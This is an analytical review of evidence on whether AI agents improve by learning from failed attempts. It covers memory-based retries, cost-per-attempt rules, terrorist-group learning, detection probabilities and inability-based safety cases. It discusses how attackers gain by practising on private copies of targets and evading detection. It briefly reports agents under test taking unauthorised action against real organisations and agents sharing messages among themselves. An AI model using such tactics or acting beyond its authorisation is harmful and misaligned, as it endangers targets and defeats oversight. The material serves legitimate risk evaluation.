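With Kimi-K2.5 on NYU CTF, CyberEvolver scored 54.7%, about 15 points higher than the 39.6% for independent attempts. If an agent given only the information that its earlier attempts had failed were to score 50%, about ten of those points would not depend on a detailed record of the failures.

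The versions that revise the scaffold should all use the same search procedure. Each would also need a second run with a single line of revisions, to measure how much the search over variants adds. A model reads the failed run and then assigns the progress scores that guide the search. If CyberEvolver used those scores to choose which variants to keep, information about the target would leak into the versions that are supposed to have none. Choosing variants at random would avoid this.

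Testers could also take a scaffold that CyberEvolver revised for one target and run it on others. If it outperformed the starting scaffold there, at least part of the improvement would be general. Fan and colleagues did not study this kind of transfer, because existing benchmarks group tasks too coarsely to show which ones share an underlying flaw.

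## Experiments on other tasks: when memory helps and when it hurts

The security experiments leave it unclear how much of the gain from failure-informed retries comes from memory. In 2026, researchers ran more strictly controlled comparisons on web tasks, robot control, programming contests and data analysis. Memory helped in some comparisons and hurt in others, sometimes within the same study.

### The same memory can help one model and hurt another

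Bai and colleagues gave three models up to six attempts at each of 740 tasks. Of these, 640 came from MiniWoB, a benchmark of small tasks on web pages, and 100 were shopping requests from WebShop. If the shared first attempt failed, one version of the agent tried again without memory. Three others used Reflexion or the adapted forms of Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, and a fifth used the VEX² scheduler. The table gives the share of tasks solved within six attempts:

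| Benchmark and model | No memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
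| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% | 58% |

None of the three older methods beat plain retries in every one of the six settings. On WebShop, Reflexion gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano (95% interval: 8 to 25) and lost 4 points with GLM, but that loss is only four requests and could be chance. The evidence of harm is stronger for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which lost 11 points with GLM on WebShop and about 3 on MiniWoB, with both intervals entirely below zero.

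How well a model does without memory doesn't explain whether memory helps it. On MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano and GLM both solved 82.5% of tasks with plain retries, but Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate and lowered GLM's. Using notes well seems to be a separate skill from solving the tasks.

The versions made the same number of attempts but used different numbers of tokens, so the gains would probably be smaller at an equal token budget.

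### Time to the first success

An agent can also keep what it has learned by continuing the same run. In the *EdgeBench* comparison, which used Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 and the best of six fresh two-hour runs scored 36.1. The comparison tested continuity within a run, not memory between sessions, and part of the continuous run's 6.9-point lead may come from not redoing the early work five times.

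Continuing one long session doesn't always work better than starting over. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 330 simulated robot tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. The agent writes a control program, runs it in a simulator, looks at what went wrong and revises it. A separate judge then scores the final program on starting positions the agent has never seen. On most tasks, the agent had either a single one-hour session or three fresh 20-minute sessions, from which the researchers kept the best program. On RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks, it had either one two-hour session or three 40-minute ones.

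On RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash had median times to first success of 21 and 36 minutes, which fit in a 40-minute session. They scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with three short sessions than with one long one. The other three models needed about an hour or more, and their scores fell by 5 to 24 points when the time was split. The largest drop was on tasks with hidden hardware faults, such as a miscalibrated arm. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a median time to first success of 28 minutes, and its score fell by 66 points with 20-minute sessions.

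Long sessions therefore do better when a short one would end before the first success, as in the earlier example where every session needed an hour of preparation. A short session can fail because the agent doesn't finish a program in time. On RoboLab, Kimi K3 submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but only 10% of its 40-minute ones.

This makes failures on a task the agent has never solved hard to interpret. The time to first success is unknown, so if twenty short attempts fail, the tester can't tell whether the task is beyond the agent or the attempts were too short.

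A longer memory within a session helps too. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of one million and 200,000 tokens. The version with the larger window was ahead by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Both versions could save notes in files, so notes apparently did not fully replace the original record of the session.

### What an attempt costs

Long attempts are expensive, partly because the model keeps rereading a growing history. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested whether long attempts justify the expense, using 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. In one condition, a model wrote complete solutions in separate calls, with no memory between them. In another, it worked inside SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it write, run and debug code. A third condition split the agent's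 budget among three fresh runs.

Independent sampling solved more problems than either kind of agent at every budget up to $2 per problem, for every model and difficulty level. It also solved more when Dong and Shigida compared equal numbers of model calls, so the price of an agent's calls can't fully explain the difference. In some failed runs, the agent kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work.

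They also derived a rule for choosing between methods. Suppose an attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*. A budget of *B* dollars pays for *B*/*c* attempts, so:

chance that all attempts fail = (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

ln(chance that all attempts fail) = −*B* × [−ln(1 − *p*)/*c*]

The quantity in square brackets is how much each dollar lowers the logarithm of the failure probability, so the best method to spend on is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. Mixing methods doesn't help, because the failure probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so moving a dollar from another method to the best one lowers the total further.

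For example, a quick attempt might succeed 5% of the time and cost $0.10, while a long one succeeds 40% of the time and costs $2. The quick attempt scores 0.51 per dollar and the long one 0.26. $10 buys 100 quick attempts, which give a 99.4% chance of at least one success, or five long attempts, which give a 92% chance.

Dividing *p* by *c* can give the wrong answer when *p* is high, though it would be simpler. A 10% chance of success for $1 and a 90% chance for $9 have the same ratio, but nine $1 attempts solve the problem only 61% of the time, because some of their successes come after the problem is already solved.

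The rule assumes that attempts are independent, that *p* is constant, and that the budget is large compared with what one attempt uses. It also applies to one task at a time. If a quick attempt has no chance of solving a task, it scores zero however little of the budget it uses, so an agent with even a small chance is better, even if it uses far more. Across a batch of tasks, a mixture of methods can do better than any single method because different methods solve different tasks.

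We can compare a failure-informed series in the same way if we count the whole series as one attempt, where *c* is its total cost and *p* is its cumulative success. The operator would run the series to the length that gives the highest score, then delete the notes and start again. Dong and Shigida make a similar argument about how many steps to allow in a single agent run.

The rule also gives the success rate that memory must reach to justify its cost. If notes make each attempt five times as expensive, as a running cheat sheet did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they have to raise a 10% success rate to 41% to break even. The memory system in *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added only about 12% to the cost of web tasks, so a rise from 10% to 11.2% would be enough.

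Dong and Shigida tested only one agent scaffold, and contest problems suit independent sampling. The problem statement contains everything the solver needs, so running code reveals little that the model couldn't work out from the text. An agent trying to get into an unfamiliar server, however, has to interact with it to learn how it works.

### Feedback that identifies the cause

A record of failures can be very useful when the same error recurs. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied agents that build prediction models for data-science competitions by exploring many versions of a program in a branching search. In two existing scaffolds, AIDE and ML-Master, errors from one branch were not available in the others, so the agent might discover dozens of times that the installed software rejected a certain command.

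Au and colleagues added a list that all branches share. When a program crashes, the system condenses the error message into a short note. It then lists banned patterns and, once another version works, the replacement that fixed the problem. They tested this on nine competitions with ten runs each, all using GPT-5-mini.

In AIDE, the share of program versions that repeated a known bug fell from 46% to 7.8% with the list. After a crash, the agent needed an average of 1.40 attempts to get back to working code, compared with 6.43 without the list. Some of that difference comes from one competition where the original agent averaged 16.5 attempts. In another competition, the averages were 1.51 with the list and 2.26 without it.

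The number of runs that would have placed in the top 10% of human competitors rose from 22 to 38 out of 90, although ten of the 16 additional runs came from a single competition. The gain can't be attributed to the list alone, because the new system also abandoned any branch that timed out. The median number of steps before the first valid submission fell from six to zero. A list built only from failures in the current run would be empty at the start, so some of the actual list's entries may have come from elsewhere.

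Still, this is close to an ideal case for learning from failure. The error message identifies the faulty command, the command fails every time, and the agent can test a replacement immediately. A record of failure helps much less when it leaves out the cause. In a separate test, Au and colleagues pushed ML-Master to tune its models more thoroughly, which led it to write code that crashed. Its memory recorded that those versions had a bug but not what caused it, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

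Partial scores can show where the problem lies even when nothing crashes. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that had to reproduce a published gravitational-wave analysis and received separate scores for the parts of its answer. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best total by at least 0.1 points. But the separate scores showed which part was weakest, and 17 submissions in one hour raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0.

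False feedback can be worse than none. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents had no judge and had to build their own success checks. One run of Claude Opus 5 based its check on 16 trials, only three of which were failures. The check later reported success in 699 trials and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent saved its verdict as a fact, which was carried into later sessions, and 637 trials ended without another attempt to grasp the object. This run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

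### Variety between attempts

Retrying without memory works only because attempts differ, and memory can reduce that variety by steering every attempt the same way. Bai and colleagues tested this by varying how often an agent saw its reflections. The agent wrote reflections after every failure, and before each new attempt the software showed them to the agent with a fixed probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

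In AlfWorld, the final success rate was 74.6% without memory, 76.1% when the agent always saw its reflections, and 81.3% when it saw them on about three-quarters of attempts. These differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in cumulative success averaged over all six attempts, where the agent that saw its reflections about three-quarters of the time beat the memory-free agent by 7.1 percentage points (95% interval: 0.9 to 13.3).

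On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the agent with reflections led the memory-free agent by one or two percentage points on the second to fourth attempts. By the fifth, the agent with reflections had answered 49% of the questions and the memory-free agent 50%.

The agent solved different tasks under different schedules. Of the 58 AlfWorld tasks it had failed on its first attempt, it solved 33 with the best of the five schedules and 49 with at least one of the five. That comparison exaggerates the value of varying the schedule, since the five schedules had five times as many attempts as any one of them.

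VEX² is designed to keep some variety, and it was the only method with a positive estimate in all six main settings. It gained 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop, though both intervals for GLM include zero. In each setting, it led the best of the other four versions, including plain retries, by 1 to 8 points. On WebShop with DeepSeek, it solved more requests than plain retries but was hardly any faster on those both methods solved. Bai and colleagues designed both VEX² and the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

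Rules that an agent sets for itself can narrow its options in the same way as a mistaken note. Wang and colleagues let Claude Fable 5.1 practise on real robot arms and then examined 34 tests in which its programs failed or only partly succeeded. In 29 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen, typically after one incident in practice. For example, the agent set a maximum reach of 49 centimetres and never tested it again, although the arm could reach 56 with the gripper tilted.

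### The strength of the model and the contents of its memory

Wang and colleagues also let agents carry a library of code and notes from one robot task to the next. This is practice on other tasks rather than a record of failures on the current one, but it shows which models can make use of a memory. The library helped most where a model already succeeded some of the time:

| Success rate without the library | Average gain from the library |
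|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |

A strong model has little room to improve, while a weak one saves little that is useful and often doesn't use what it has saved. DeepSeek V4 Flash used library code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs. The averages cover 25 combinations of model and task set, but only two are in the lowest band, so that band's average of 3.0 is uncertain. Individual results also vary a lot. Two DeepSeek runs with a library and the same setup differed by 20.9 points.

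The contents of the library also matter. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library and 42.4% with its own, which mostly recorded where to find objects. It scored 60.6% with a library that Claude Opus 5 had written and 55.7% with Kimi K3's, so it could use a good library even though it had not written one.

Strong models can still benefit from memory when there is room to improve. Hippo compares eight attempts at a task, writes a lesson about what distinguished the good attempts from the bad, and replaces older lessons that conflict with it. Song and colleagues tested it on web tasks from WebArena and on software repairs with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Hippo raised the average success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 points for every model on both benchmarks.

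Memory methods that mainly add entries did worse. In a series of 450 software tasks, ReasoningBank and another such method helped GPT-5.6 Sol at first, but the model's success rate eventually fell below what it achieved without memory. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Hippo held 83. Song and colleagues suggest that useful lessons became harder to find and that the agent kept retrieving mistaken ones.

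They also argue that any new memory method should have to beat plain retries. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% for a single attempt on those sites. An operator who could recognise a success would therefore have done about as well with eight plain attempts as with one Hippo attempt, though a Hippo agent could retry too.

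Newer models seem to improve faster within a run. *EdgeBench* estimates that agents' learning speed, measured as points gained in two hours, doubles about every three months. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, ByteDance's researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

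This estimate rests on only 18 tasks and less than a year of releases, and the trend line follows only the top two models at each date. The measure also has no memory-free control. A model that guesses better will gain more points in two hours even if it learns nothing from its mistakes. If the trend is real, though, an older model's results with memory may be weak evidence of what a newer one can learn from the same failures.

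### When every earlier attempt has failed

For a dangerous capability, the hardest case to assess is an agent that has never succeeded. It has no working example to build on, so anything it learns about the task has to come from its failures. Song and colleagues sorted Hippo's lessons by how the eight attempts behind them had turned out, then measured the change in success on later WebArena tasks that received those lessons:

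| Outcome of the eight attempts | Average gain on later tasks |
|---|---|
| Most succeeded | 23.0 points |
| Most failed | 13.0 points |
| All failed | 3.3 points |

The gap may overstate the value of having a success to learn from. Tasks on which all eight attempts fail are hard, and the similar tasks where those lessons are applied are probably hard too. On the other hand, the model that diagnosed failures on WebArena could see the correct answers. An agent facing a real target could not, so it might gain less than 3.3 points.

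An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests why successes matter. When a model wrote a separate lesson from each attempt and only added to its memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.3% on WebArena, below the 64.2% it scored with no memory. When the model compared the attempts first, the score was 70.1%. If all the attempts failed, comparing them can show which mistakes they share but not which approach works.

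One success can be enough for an agent to learn how to solve similar tasks. In one WebArena task, an agent had to create a private project and add two members, and it succeeded in one of eight attempts. The lesson drawn from that success was that a link about inviting members led to a help page rather than to the membership settings. On each of four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded in all eight with the lesson. This example shows that an agent with a pass@8 of zero may be missing only one fact, though the researchers picked it to illustrate their method.

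The security results are more favourable to learning from failure alone. CyberEvolver, which had only failures on each target to learn from, solved many targets that 16 independent attempts never solved. The WebShop results are similar. VEX² solved every request that plain retries solved, plus 16 more with DeepSeek and 17 more with GPT-5.4 nano.

These results don't contradict Hippo's, because Hippo carried its lessons to different tasks, while CyberEvolver and VEX² tried the same target or request again. Many failures reveal something specific, such as which product is wrong, that helps on the next attempt at the same request but not on other requests. WebShop failures can also show how close the agent came. In one case, the record of a failed purchase included a score of 0.67. On AlfWorld, where the agent received no such score, retries with reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retries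 missed, but missed 13 that plain retries solved.

Learning may have played no part in some of the newly solved tasks. Luck probably explains little of CyberEvolver's lead, since going from 4 to 16 independent attempts added so few solved targets. But much of the lead may come from a better general scaffold or from the search over variants.

An agent that keeps failing at one target can also learn from successes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that inherited libraries, drawn from the best programs for earlier tasks, raised success by 8 to 10 points, including on robot tasks that a model had never solved without one. An operator could also let an agent practise on easier targets, or give it notes from a stronger model, before it returns to the target it failed.

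The experiments provide the least evidence about the hardest tasks. For CyberEvolver's targets, "never solved" means 16 failed fresh attempts, and for the web tasks it means eight or fewer. A more direct test would take tasks that an agent had failed in 100 fresh attempts and compare 20 failure-informed retries with 20 more fresh attempts on each task. The extra fresh attempts are necessary because an agent that has failed 100 times may still have a *p* of 1%, which gives it an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 20 without learning anything.

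## Persistent human attackers, detection and targets that do not reset

In most of the experiments so far, an agent could fail without consequences because the tester restored the target and nobody tried to stop the next attempt. People who attack real organisations don't have these advantages, but they can persist for years and remember what went wrong. Their record gives some idea of how much persistence helps when a failure can also alert the defender.

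### Learning from failed attacks

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, looked for common patterns in repeated failure using records of 776,721 applications for US medical research grants, 58,111 startups with venture-capital funding, and 170,350 terrorist attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, and measured how well an attack had gone by how many people it wounded.

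Groups wounded more people in the next-to-last attack of a series than in the first, but long streaks of failure were more common than pure chance predicts. Neither pure chance nor steady learning explains both findings. If success were pure chance, later failures would be no better than earlier ones and very long streaks would be rare. Steady learning would make later failures better, but it would also make long streaks even rarer.

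Long streaks of failures alone don't rule out chance, because a mix of capable and incapable groups would also produce them, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks flattens an agent's success curve. Yin and colleagues respond that, among groups with many failures, those that eventually succeeded did about as well on their first attempt as those that never succeeded. But the number of people wounded in one attack is a rough measure of a group's ability, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

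Their model treats each attempt as a collection of parts. For each part, the attacker either reuses the best version from its last *m* attempts or makes a new one, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1. If the best remembered version has quality *x*, then:

chance of making a new version = (1 − *x*)^*α*

The attacker therefore tends to keep good parts and replace bad ones, and a larger *α* makes it more likely to keep what it has. Reusing an old version takes no time, unlike making a new one.

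If *m* is zero, the attempts are independent. In the model, the benefit of remembering more attempts changes abruptly at a threshold, *m* = 1/*α*, rather than growing a little with each one. The attacker loses a version of quality *x* only after replacing it about *m* times in a row, which has a probability of roughly (1 − *x*)^(*αm*), so the version lasts for about 1/(1 − *x*)^(*αm*) attempts. The average lifetime over all values of *x* is finite when *αm* is below 1 and infinite when it is 1 or more. Below the threshold, the attacker keeps losing its best work, and its attempts improve slightly and then stagnate. Above it, attempts keep improving and getting faster.

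With *α* = 0.6, the value that Yin and colleagues used in their simulations, the threshold is 1.67, so an attacker that remembers only its last attempt stagnates. One that remembers its last two keeps improving, and in the long run each doubling of the number of attempts cuts its time per attempt by about 11%. For an attacker that remembers three, the cut is about 23%, and remembering more than three doesn't increase it.

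Two groups could therefore start almost alike and end up very differently. The terrorism data are consistent with this. Groups that eventually killed someone attacked at shorter and shorter intervals and wounded more people in their second attack than in their first. The other groups showed neither trend, although they made about as many attempts. The difference in timing appeared early in the series, but for terrorist groups it was only just statistically significant.

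Recruitment, as well as learning, could shorten the intervals, because a group that gains members after each attack can attack more often. Yin and colleagues object that the leading recruitment model allows only one rate of acceleration and does not predict performance. But a larger group might also wound more people, so recruitment could explain part of both trends. Not every group aims to kill, though the results were the same when the researchers kept only the types of attack directed at people.

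The threshold might matter for agents whose scaffolds keep only a short memory, as Reflexion did, but it is unknown where it would lie for a language model. The model also assumes that the attacker can judge each part of a failed attempt separately, as with the lock whose dials show when they are set correctly, and not every target allows that.

### A group that learned badly and persisted

Counts of attacks don't show what a group learned from them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The study's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Wittes (2011) reprints its main observations in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's biological weapons programme failed, but its chemical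 programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005) divides a group's learning into four processes: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was particularly bad at interpretation. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it went ahead with a biological attack even though its own tests had found no effect. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) recounts that senior members often exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. Secrecy also kept the work among a small group of leaders, which limited the skills they could draw on.

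After repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek thinks this unlikely. Still, the mistaken explanation favoured replacing the biological programme with the chemical one, which the cult eventually did, and the change worked.

Researchers draw different lessons from the failures. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes them as a sign of how demanding a biological attack is, because the cult failed despite having money, dedicated members and strong motivation. Danzig's team warns that failures may be a sign of activity that could succeed if it continues, more than a comfort. The two views are compatible, because repeated failures can show that one method is hard without showing that the group will stick to it.

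Fox News reported that Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, with groups firing blanks until they hit a loaded chamber. That comparison fits independent attempts better than it fits Aum, which changed its approach. Aum is also a single case, and it has been studied this much because it eventually succeeded. Groups that failed a few times and gave up leave researchers much less to examine.

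### How an agent differs from a human attacker

An agent that keeps notes goes through the same four processes as a terrorist group, but the costs are very different. Aum was prepared to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes, while Wei and colleagues ran dozens of attempts at school-level exercises on a budget of under $36. The tasks aren't comparable, but an operator with little money can afford many more failures than a group that has to build a factory.

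Agents also work faster than people and are easier to copy. An operator can start a hundred copies of an agent and give each one the full notes from every earlier attempt, while a human group can't copy its experts. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied a related field but, according to Bleek, lacked the practical knowledge that comes from working with bacteria. RAND lists keeping a capability after losing members as one of the main reasons a group needs to learn, whereas an agent's operator can preserve a capability by backing up a folder.

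Copies of a model share its weaknesses, though. If the model tends to overlook one part of a server, a hundred copies may all overlook it, while a hundred people with different training might include someone who checks it.

The comparison is less clear for memory. A log of an agent's commands and their results is more accurate than a progress report written to please a leader. But a model must interpret the log and can misread its own failures, as the Reflexion agent did with the mug and the lamp. A person also brings years of experience to each attempt without looking it up, while a new session starts with only the model's training and whatever the scaffold supplies.

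Human attackers also fear arrest. When police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police did not know the facilities existed. An AI agent cannot go to prison, but fear of prison may still limit how many attempts its operator is willing to make.

### Targets that do not reset

Wei and colleagues divide targets according to whether an attacker can return to the starting state. A *stateful target* keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as when a login page locks an account after several failures or a website blocks an attacker's address. On a non-stateful target, the attacker can restore the starting state or work on identical copies. An attacker with a copy of a program file, for instance, can start every attempt to analyse it from the same file, and the program's owner never sees the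 failures.

In their calculations, Wei and colleagues assume that a stateful target allows only one attempt. The attacker can then improve the agent only in advance, by training the model further or redesigning its workflow on practice tasks. Both usually take more computing power than retrying. Under this assumption, retries on the real target add no risk, whether they are independent or informed by earlier failures, and the risk depends only on the success rate of a single attempt.

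Attackers often get more than one attempt, although assuming only one is a convenient simplification. A login page that locks an account after five failures allows five guesses, and more if the attacker has several accounts to try. Wei and colleagues themselves describe attackers who gather information about a target and reproduce its behaviour to practise offline.

When an agent can practise on a copy of the target, testing it on fresh attempts can greatly understate its chance of success on the real one. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of success on a fresh attempt, and its operator builds a copy of the target. The agent practises until it finds an approach that works on the copy. If such an approach has a 50% chance of also working on the real target, the agent's first real attempt has a 50% chance of success, compared with 2% without the practice.

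An attacker may also be content with any of several similar targets. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into each of 100 companies and tries each once, it has an 87% chance of getting into at least one, provided the outcomes are independent. If the companies use the same software, what the agent learns from failing at the first may help it with the others. Its attempts are then like failure-informed retries, even though it tries each company only once. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company gains less from attempts at others.

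Some changes to a stateful target help the attacker. An agent that takes over one account but fails to reach its goal may still have that account on the next attempt, like the five-stage agent that kept its finished stages. A tester who restores the target after every failure erases this progress, but also removes any locks and blocks that the failure caused, so the measured rate could be too low or too high for a persistent attacker.

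### When each failure risks detection

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of ending the whole campaign, because the defender notices it and shuts the attacker out for good. With independent attempts, an agent that fails and escapes detection is back in the position it started from. If *S* is its chance of eventually succeeding with no limit on attempts, then:

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

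Solving for *S* gives:

*S* = *p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

If *p* is 2% and *d* is 10%, *S* is 0.02/0.118, or about 17%. The agent would be certain to succeed eventually without detection, but detection shortens the campaign to 8.5 attempts on average, so the agent gains little from being allowed unlimited attempts.

When *p* and *d* are both small, *S* is close to *p*/(*p* + *d*), so avoiding detection helps an attacker about as much as becoming more capable. In this example, either halving *d* or doubling *p* raises the chance of success from 17% to 29%.

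Now suppose the agent learns, and its chance of success doubles after each failure, from 2% to 4%, 8% and so on until it reaches 64% on the sixth attempt and stays there. The calculation is the same as for any series with changing success rates, except that the agent also has to escape detection after each failure. Its chance of eventual success is about 65%:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Independent attempts | Success rate doubles up to 64% |
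|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 5% | 29% | 81% |
| 10% | 17% | 65% |
| 20% | 9% | 41% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Learning from failure does not affect an agent's eventual success if nobody ever stops it, because it succeeds anyway. Learning also makes no difference if the first failure ends the campaign, because the agent has no chance to use what it learned. Between these extremes, the eventual success rates of agents that learn and agents that retry independently can differ by more than 50 percentage points.

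The agent also needs to learn early. If its success rate jumps from 2% to 64% after a single failure, its chance of eventual success is 86%. If the same jump comes after ten failures, that chance is 39%, because the defender has usually ended the campaign by then. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, rewritten prompts seemed to give a small lead around the fifth attempt. That lead could therefore matter more on a guarded target than on one that allows ten attempts without penalty.

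In practice, detection takes time, so an agent's speed matters. Suppose the defender needs a day to respond to the first failure. A person who can make two attempts in that day, each with a 2% chance, has about a 4% chance of success before the response. An operator who runs 50 independent copies of an agent, each with the same 2% chance, has a 64% chance. Copies that run at the same time can't learn from one another's completed attempts. The attacker therefore has to choose between speed and learning, unless the copies share what they find while they run, as the agents on the improvised message board did in 2026.

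Detection doesn't always end a campaign, either. Aum shelved its weapons programmes several times because of police action, but kept returning to them. It dismantled its facilities in 1990, then revived the biological programme in 1992. Police pressure greatly delayed the cult, but an attacker who returns after each setback has a better chance than the table suggests.

A defender can also interrupt an attempt that would have worked, which lowers *p*. The table leaves this out because it assumes that detection happens only after a failure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts on a network simulated by AISI, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. If each step had carried a 2% chance of detection, an agent that otherwise succeeded 20% of the time would have succeeded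 about 10% of the time.

Testers can measure this effect directly by adding a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design in which an attacking agent works on the same simulated network with and without AI agents defending it. The defences range from guarding a single chokepoint to protecting each machine. A test like this could also estimate *d* by recording how often a failed attempt alerts the defender.

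### Defenders also learn

Defenders as well as attackers can learn from a failed attempt. Some responses are automatic. Wei and colleagues note that repeated login attempts often lead a system to lock accounts or record more of what users do. An alert can also start an investigation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test on 28 July 2026. The team investigated and discovered that agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

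If defenders repair weaknesses after each failure, an attacker may never succeed, even with unlimited attempts. Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 2% and the defender's repairs cut it by a fifth after every failure. The agent's chance of ever succeeding is about 10%, even if the defender never blocks it from trying again. An agent that learns just fast enough to cancel out the repairs keeps its 2% chance on every attempt and is certain to succeed eventually.

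Johnson and colleagues modelled terrorist attacks as a race of this kind, in work that Yin and colleagues summarise. After each attack, the attackers' advantage over the defenders moves one step up or down, and attacks become more frequent as the advantage grows. The time between attacks falls quickly if most steps favour the attackers, and stays roughly constant if the defenders keep pace. The steady intervals that Yin and colleagues found among unsuccessful groups might therefore reflect effective defenders rather than groups that failed to learn.

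Defenders can learn from a failed attack only if they notice and investigate it. The authorities did not notice Aum's first large biological attacks. During a later one, neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. At the time, Japan also had no law specifically banning the manufacture of poison gas.

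A response can also fail to address the cause of the problem, as when OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July 2026 but left the agents able to write new ones.

An attacker who practises on a private copy of the target avoids almost all of this risk, because the defender never sees the failures. The first attempt the defender can learn from may then already have a good chance of success.

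## Whether a low success rate per attempt can support an inability claim

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what a persistent user could do with it, including one who practises where nobody can see the failures. An inability argument tries to settle this without relying on the user's good intentions or on anyone's defences. Its main evidence is usually a low success rate in tests. To get from that rate to a claim about persistent users, the developer has to argue roughly as follows:

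1. On fresh attempts at the test tasks, the agent's success rate *p* is low.
2. The tests drew out the model's full ability.
3. Users will make at most *N* attempts.
4. After failures, later attempts are no likelier to succeed than the first.
5. So the chance that a user ever succeeds stays below a stated limit.

If the four premises hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. Under premise 4, every conditional success rate *p*ₜ is at most *p*, so the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts can't exceed 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a *p* of at most 0.1% and 50 attempts, the limit is 4.9%. Without premise 4, a low *p* limits only the chance of success on the first attempt.

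### Published inability arguments

The standard version in *Safety Cases* has counterparts for most of these premises. Testers train the system further on examples of how to do a set of proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and show that it still fails them. They argue that this training would have brought out any hidden ability. The closest counterpart to premise 4 is the claim that the system stays incapable as it learns. The paper gives the example of a model that picks up missing knowledge through further training on conversations with experts, but an agent could also learn from notes on its own failures. Premise 3 has no counterpart, because the argument is meant to hold even if the developer releases the model openly and removes every restriction.

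Goemans and colleagues apply this form to cyberattacks. They divide the risk into scenarios, such as a person without technical skills using the model to attack critical infrastructure, and choose capture-the-flag tasks to represent each one. The model passes if it can't raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The main text of their template doesn't specify a number of attempts. The template's claims are all-or-nothing, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to them in future versions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a system doesn't cross any of a list of capability "red lines".

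*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes two ways of showing inability. A direct argument relies on tests of the dangerous action itself, or something close to it, while an indirect argument relies on tests of a skill that the action is assumed to require. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an indirect argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both situational awareness (the model's understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.

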